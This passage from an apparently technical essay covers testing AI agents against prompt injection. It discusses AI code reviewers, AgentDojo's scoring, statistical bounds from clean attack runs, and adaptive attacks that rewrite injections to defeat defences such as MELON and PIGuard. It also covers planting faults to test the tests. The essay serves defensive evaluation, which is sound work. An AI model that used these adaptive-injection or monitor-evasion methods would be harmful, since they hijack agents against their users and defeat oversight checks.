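The gain is smaller than it looks because the second list is much longer. Its 343 extra rules included 51 failures, while picking 343 rules at random from those with full marks would have found about 39. Another 111 failures were on neither list, so only play revealed them.

Dependencies can still help a reviewer understand a failure. In *Grand Atelier 2D*, a player who submits a poor collection is supposed to lose 12 points of reputation. The code checked the collection's quality, and the reader gave it credit for doing so. But the function that handles submissions accepted only good collections, so no player could receive the penalty. Similarly, a reviewer of Alice's agent who finds the check before `send_email` also has to follow what happens after a refusal. One of the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's file server was in what happened after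 a refusal.

### Could an AI replace the human reviewer?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can now do everything that teams want from human code review. A person usually reads only the lines that changed, whereas an agent can also read the whole file, its history and the tests. People who review an agent's code tend to approve it because it looks right and the tests pass, and they can't keep up with the amount agents write. He also cites research at Microsoft which concluded that human reviewers rarely catch deep logical errors.

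He would still have people review high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. Those categories would surely include the rules that keep a stranger's text away from `send_email`, so even under his argument a human would review security designs. His argument also rests on earlier studies, many of them about writing or repairing code, rather than on a new comparison.

Monperrus accepts the objection that an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 programming problems with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The reviewer could rewrite the draft code but not run it.

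| Writer | Reviewer | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken | Problems solved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 3 | 3 | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | 91.4% → 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | 71.6% → 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 | 5 | 71.6% → 89.7% |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failures, so it could recognize many of them. Each reviewer repaired three of Claude's ten failures, and using a different model as the reviewer mainly added new mistakes. On these problems, the reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than whether it was a different model.

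*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) gives somewhat more support to the objection. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%, still missing more than four in ten. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside models, were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so here too the models' ability may explain the difference.

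AI reviewers also raise false alarms, and their rates vary widely. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* reports an experiment in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs.

In that 2026 paper, the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, although all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. More detailed instructions can make a model more inclined to find fault with correct code, according to *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026).

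### Instructions hidden in the code

The other objection, which is specific to AI, is that a reviewing agent is open to prompt injection because it reads text that somebody else wrote. An attacker who submits a change can use a comment to tell the reviewer to overlook a vulnerability. Deleting comments before the review is not enough, because names and strings in the code can also carry instructions. Monperrus counts this as a new kind of attack that human reviewers don't face, and says that no complete defence exists.

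In the terms used for Alice's agent, the submitted code is the source and the approval is the sink. FIDES restricts answers to a few permitted values, but doing so offers little protection here because a reviewer's answer may be just "approve" or "reject", and the attacker wants to control that choice.

A test that runs the code is harder to influence this way. A comment in the program can't change whether a marker planted in the budget shows up in an outgoing email. But if an AI reads the program to choose which tests to run, a hidden instruction could still steer it away from the right test.

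### When tests and reviewers mislead

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform whose operator had no formal training in software engineering. Agents wrote the code and other agents reviewed it. The operator tried out changes on a private copy and decided what went into use. Trying out changes worked well for things she could see, such as web pages, but for backups and audits she had to rely on what other software reported.

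Those reports were sometimes wrong. Several monitors checked that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without producing an error. Another report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so if 80 out of 100 checks passed and the other 20 never started, it would show 100%. The most disruptive failure came from a monitor that wrongly flagged long-running work as a fault and repeatedly tried to repair it.

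More reviewers would not necessarily have solved this. The reviewing agents came from the same model family as the agent that wrote the code, and the operator still had to judge what each had actually examined. Ferris and Bonilla studied only one project and can't say whether its methods reduced the number of defects.

"I don't trust a test just because it passes," the operator told the researchers. She responded by having failures recreated on purpose to confirm that the matching checks would catch them. For Alice's agent, a tester could switch off the check before `send_email` and run the leak test again. If the test still passes when the agent sends Carol the budget, it doesn't detect the leak.

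## How much does a passed attack test prove?

A passed attack test proves that the attacks in it failed against one version of the system. If the tester drew those attacks at random from those the system will face, they can use the result to calculate an upper limit on how often attacks succeed. But real attackers study a defence and choose their inputs to suit it. When researchers did the same, some defences that had stopped 98% or more of a standard set of attacks failed against at least 95% of the new ones.

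### Zero successes in a thousand attacks

Suppose each attack succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others. Then n attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, a tester rules out any p that would have made a clean result less than 5% likely. The limit is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 clean attacks, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 0.3%.

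If 0.3% of attacks succeed, an attacker with 1,000 tries succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. To hold that attacker to a 5% chance of success, the rate would have to be about 0.005%, and the tester would need roughly 58,000 failed attacks in a row to show this with 95% confidence.

Repeating an attack does not count as testing a new one. In one part of their banking tests, Garby and colleagues tried 47 combinations of task and attack three times each, and against two of the models no attack succeeded in any of the 141 runs. Treating these as 141 independent attacks would imply that the agent resists more than about 98% of such attacks. They counted the 47 combinations instead and concluded only that it resists at least 92.4%.

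Even a correct bound applies only to attacks drawn the way the tester drew them. If a bug made the check before `send_email` accept any address containing two @ signs, a thousand ordinary attack notes would still all fail, and the 0.3% bound would be true of notes like those. But an attacker who learned of the bug would use such an address and get past the check every time.

### How AgentDojo keeps score

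CaMeL, FIDES and Randori all resisted nearly every attack on AgentDojo, so the strength of that evidence depends on how the benchmark works. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four settings: an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. Each has its own tools, invented data, tasks a user might request and goals an attacker might have. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting produces 629 test cases from 97 user tasks. The version *SecOPD* (2026) describes has 949 cases.

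The data contains placeholders where an outsider could plausibly write, such as the body of an email, and AgentDojo fills them with text from a fixed template. The strongest of the original templates presents the attacker's goal as an important message that the agent must deal with first. Its success depended heavily on small details of wording. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded in 47.7% of cases with the right names for the user and the model, but in only 23.2% with the wrong user name.

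A short program then checks the simulated data to see whether the attack achieved its goal, such as sending an email. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

These checks give repeatable results, but they can miscount. One goal in the travel setting counts as achieved if certain text appears, so an agent that only quotes hotel reviews word for word can be counted as hijacked. Garby and colleagues note that this explains one of the two successes recorded against CaMeL in its designers' evaluation. *AgentDojo* can also miss a real failure. *Render Before Reading* (2026) points out that the strict check records a failed attack if an agent obeys the attacker but sends money to the wrong account.

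Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, also found problems in how AgentDojo scores the user's task. In some cases the planted text replaces information the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill, so no agent could finish the task. One check requires the recipient's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent fails if it sends a second message after the right one. After they fixed such cases, GPT-4o completed 72% of user tasks under attack, up from 61%.

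A clean run may also mean that the agent never opened the poisoned file. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) addresses this by recording whether the planted text appeared in the tool results shown to the model. It also looks for tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

AgentDojo doesn't test for some leaks. Debenedetti and colleagues note that it doesn't cover an agent that handles several tasks in a row without clearing its conversation. A delayed leak like the one through Alice's notes would therefore be hard to catch with AgentDojo.

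### Attacks that change to fit the defence

Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that testing against fixed attacks was not enough, because it is easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack. For example, repeating the user's request after each tool result worked reasonably well against their attack template, but they doubted that it would stop an attacker who planned for it.

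*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested that defence and 11 others, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The automated attacks repeatedly proposed a text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result, and used the best attempts to write new ones. This search raised the success rate against the repeated-request defence from a few percent at most to above 95%. In a contest with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 participants between them beat all 40 challenges. On some scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the contestants, taken together, in all of them.

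Government testers had seen a similar jump earlier. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agent used an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, the testers developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, then tried them on workspace tasks they had set aside. The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, though the testers hadn't designed them for those settings.

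Studies from 2026 used more automated methods that required fewer resources. *AutoDojo* (2026) presents a tool that revises AgentDojo's injections with a few queries to a language model. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with injections found on real websites. They ran each injection against a web-browsing agent, had a model work out why the injection failed, and rewrote it up to 64 times. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) examines Progent, which enforces its rules outside the agent's model.

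| Study | What the attacks targeted | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 2% | 96% |
| CAISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | PromptArmor, which detects and removes injections | 8% | 75.5% |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | Their own filter, which rewrites tool results | 0% | 30% |
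| *AutoDojo* | PIGuard, a classifier that flags injections | 0% | 28% |
| Chen and colleagues | Several models browsing the web | 0.5–4% | 31–95% |
| *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* | Progent | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Part of the increase comes from trying more often. If each try had an independent 4% chance of success, 64 tries would succeed at least once 93% of the time without any rewriting. Repeating an unchanged attack gains less in practice. CAISI tried attacks with five different goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. With an independent 57% chance per try, it would have risen to almost 100%. Some attacks must therefore have had a much lower chance than the average, and an attacker needs a new text for those.

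The result also depends on the attacker. PIGuard let through 28% of attacks in *AutoDojo* and 71% in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, although the two tests used different models and tasks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports attack success rates of up to 50% for a group of defences that includes PIGuard. Each success rate applies to one defence against one attacker, and a later attacker may do better.

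The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke relied on instructing the model, training it, screening its text or hiding a secret check from the attacker. None used information-flow control, so the results are weak evidence about a check like the one in FIDES, which does not depend on the model noticing an attack. Progent, the exception in the table, also works outside the agent's model, and *AutoDojo* did not raise the rate against it either.

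A failed adaptive attack may only mean that the attack was poor. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* warns that its own attack on Progent was handmade and may have been weak. In *RAISED* (2026), an automated attacker designed to learn from partial success never scored above zero against most defences, so it had nothing to learn from. The researchers did not count this as evidence of robustness.

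### Testing what the design assumes

A tester can find better attacks by reading a defence's design. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, is an example. It runs the agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same tool results. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON attributes the call to something in the data.

MELON assumes that an injection has the same effect in both runs. Nasr and colleagues first ran their search without a description of how MELON works, and it reached a 76% success rate because some texts happened to affect only the first run. When they added a full description, the search soon produced injections designed to behave differently in the two runs, and the rate rose to 95%. A reviewer who had written down the assumption could have requested a test of such injections at the start.

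The same approach works for Alice's agent. Its design assumes that notes keep their labels, that every tool's list of inputs is complete, and that nothing outside the label tracker reacts to a blocked call. Testers can write a test for each assumption that tries to make it false. A benchmark of general attacks may never test these assumptions, however many cases it has.

CAISI recommends reporting results for each attacker goal as well as the average. Its testers often got the agent to download and run a malicious program, but rarely succeeded in stealing a large number of files. An average that combines these results with those for sending a harmless email is a poor measure of the likely damage.

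### Planting faults to test the tests

Switching off one check shows whether a single test detects the change. To measure a whole set of tests, a tester can make many copies of the agent, each with a different deliberate fault, and run the tests on every copy. One copy's `save_note` might drop the label, and another copy might start each retry with clean labels. The share of copies that fail at least one test is an estimate of how often the tests detect faults of this kind.

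That share determines how much a pass is worth. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent loses a label somewhere. Xiong and colleagues found that developers' tests for ten agents caught an average of 34% of planted faults. If the tests for Alice's agent are equally sensitive and never raise false alarms, a pass lowers the reviewer's estimate to

(0.2 × 0.66) / (0.2 × 0.66 + 0.8) ≈ 14%.

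With tests that catch 90% of such faults, a pass would lower it to about 2%.

Garby and colleagues' experiments with CaMeL allow a rough check of AgentDojo itself. Running CaMeL without its policies is like planting a very large fault, because nothing then checks the labels before a tool call. Of the 622 completed attack runs without policies, 617 still failed, compared with all 588 when the policies were on. If the policies had no effect and the runs were independent, all five successful attacks would fall in the runs without policies about 4% of the time. More than 1,200 runs therefore barely revealed that the checks were missing, largely because separating planning from reading stops most of these attacks by itself. One scripted run that tries to send Carol the budget would reveal the missing checks.

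Planted faults can only represent mistakes that somebody has thought of. Tests that catch every planted fault can still miss other mistakes, as Hriţcu and colleagues found when they wrote their proof.

When an attack works only if the model complies, the 3/n rule also gives the number of times to repeat the test. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from an attack that works 2% of the time, a tester has to run it about 150 times.

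### What the test covers that the code does not

One argument for testing is that an attack test runs the whole agent as deployed, with its particular model, prompts and settings. Kim and colleagues argue that the risks of agents arise from combining models with ordinary software, so protecting each component separately is not enough. For example, Chen and colleagues found that some models recognised an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while carrying out a task. Testing only whether the models could detect the injection would have missed the agents' vulnerability to it.

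The choice of model alone can change the result greatly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models across 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack had to cause the harmful action and, in almost every scenario, keep the agent's final answer from revealing it. Attacks succeeded against every model, but the success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No one could have predicted this seventeenfold difference by reading the scenarios' code.

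These rates don't predict how often real attacks would succeed. Contestants had an easier task because they could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause, but they had only one turn to cause it. They also chose which models to attack, though the organisers hid the models' names. Even the lowest rate matters to a tester, because 100 attempts at a 0.5% success rate would all fail 61% of the time.

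For every model, the number of successful attacks kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants did not appear to be running out of attacks that worked. However, the organisers removed only exact duplicates, so many of the later successes may be rewordings of earlier ones.

A passed attack test can become outdated when the developer changes the model or turns on a setting such as Continue's automatic mode. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that successful attacks on more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. A developer who switches to a cheaper model could therefore start retesting with attacks that succeeded against the most robust models.

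Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026. It has also opened a three-week bounty for attacks on production agents, including the software around the model, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Attackers in the bounty face the approval settings and filters that customers use.
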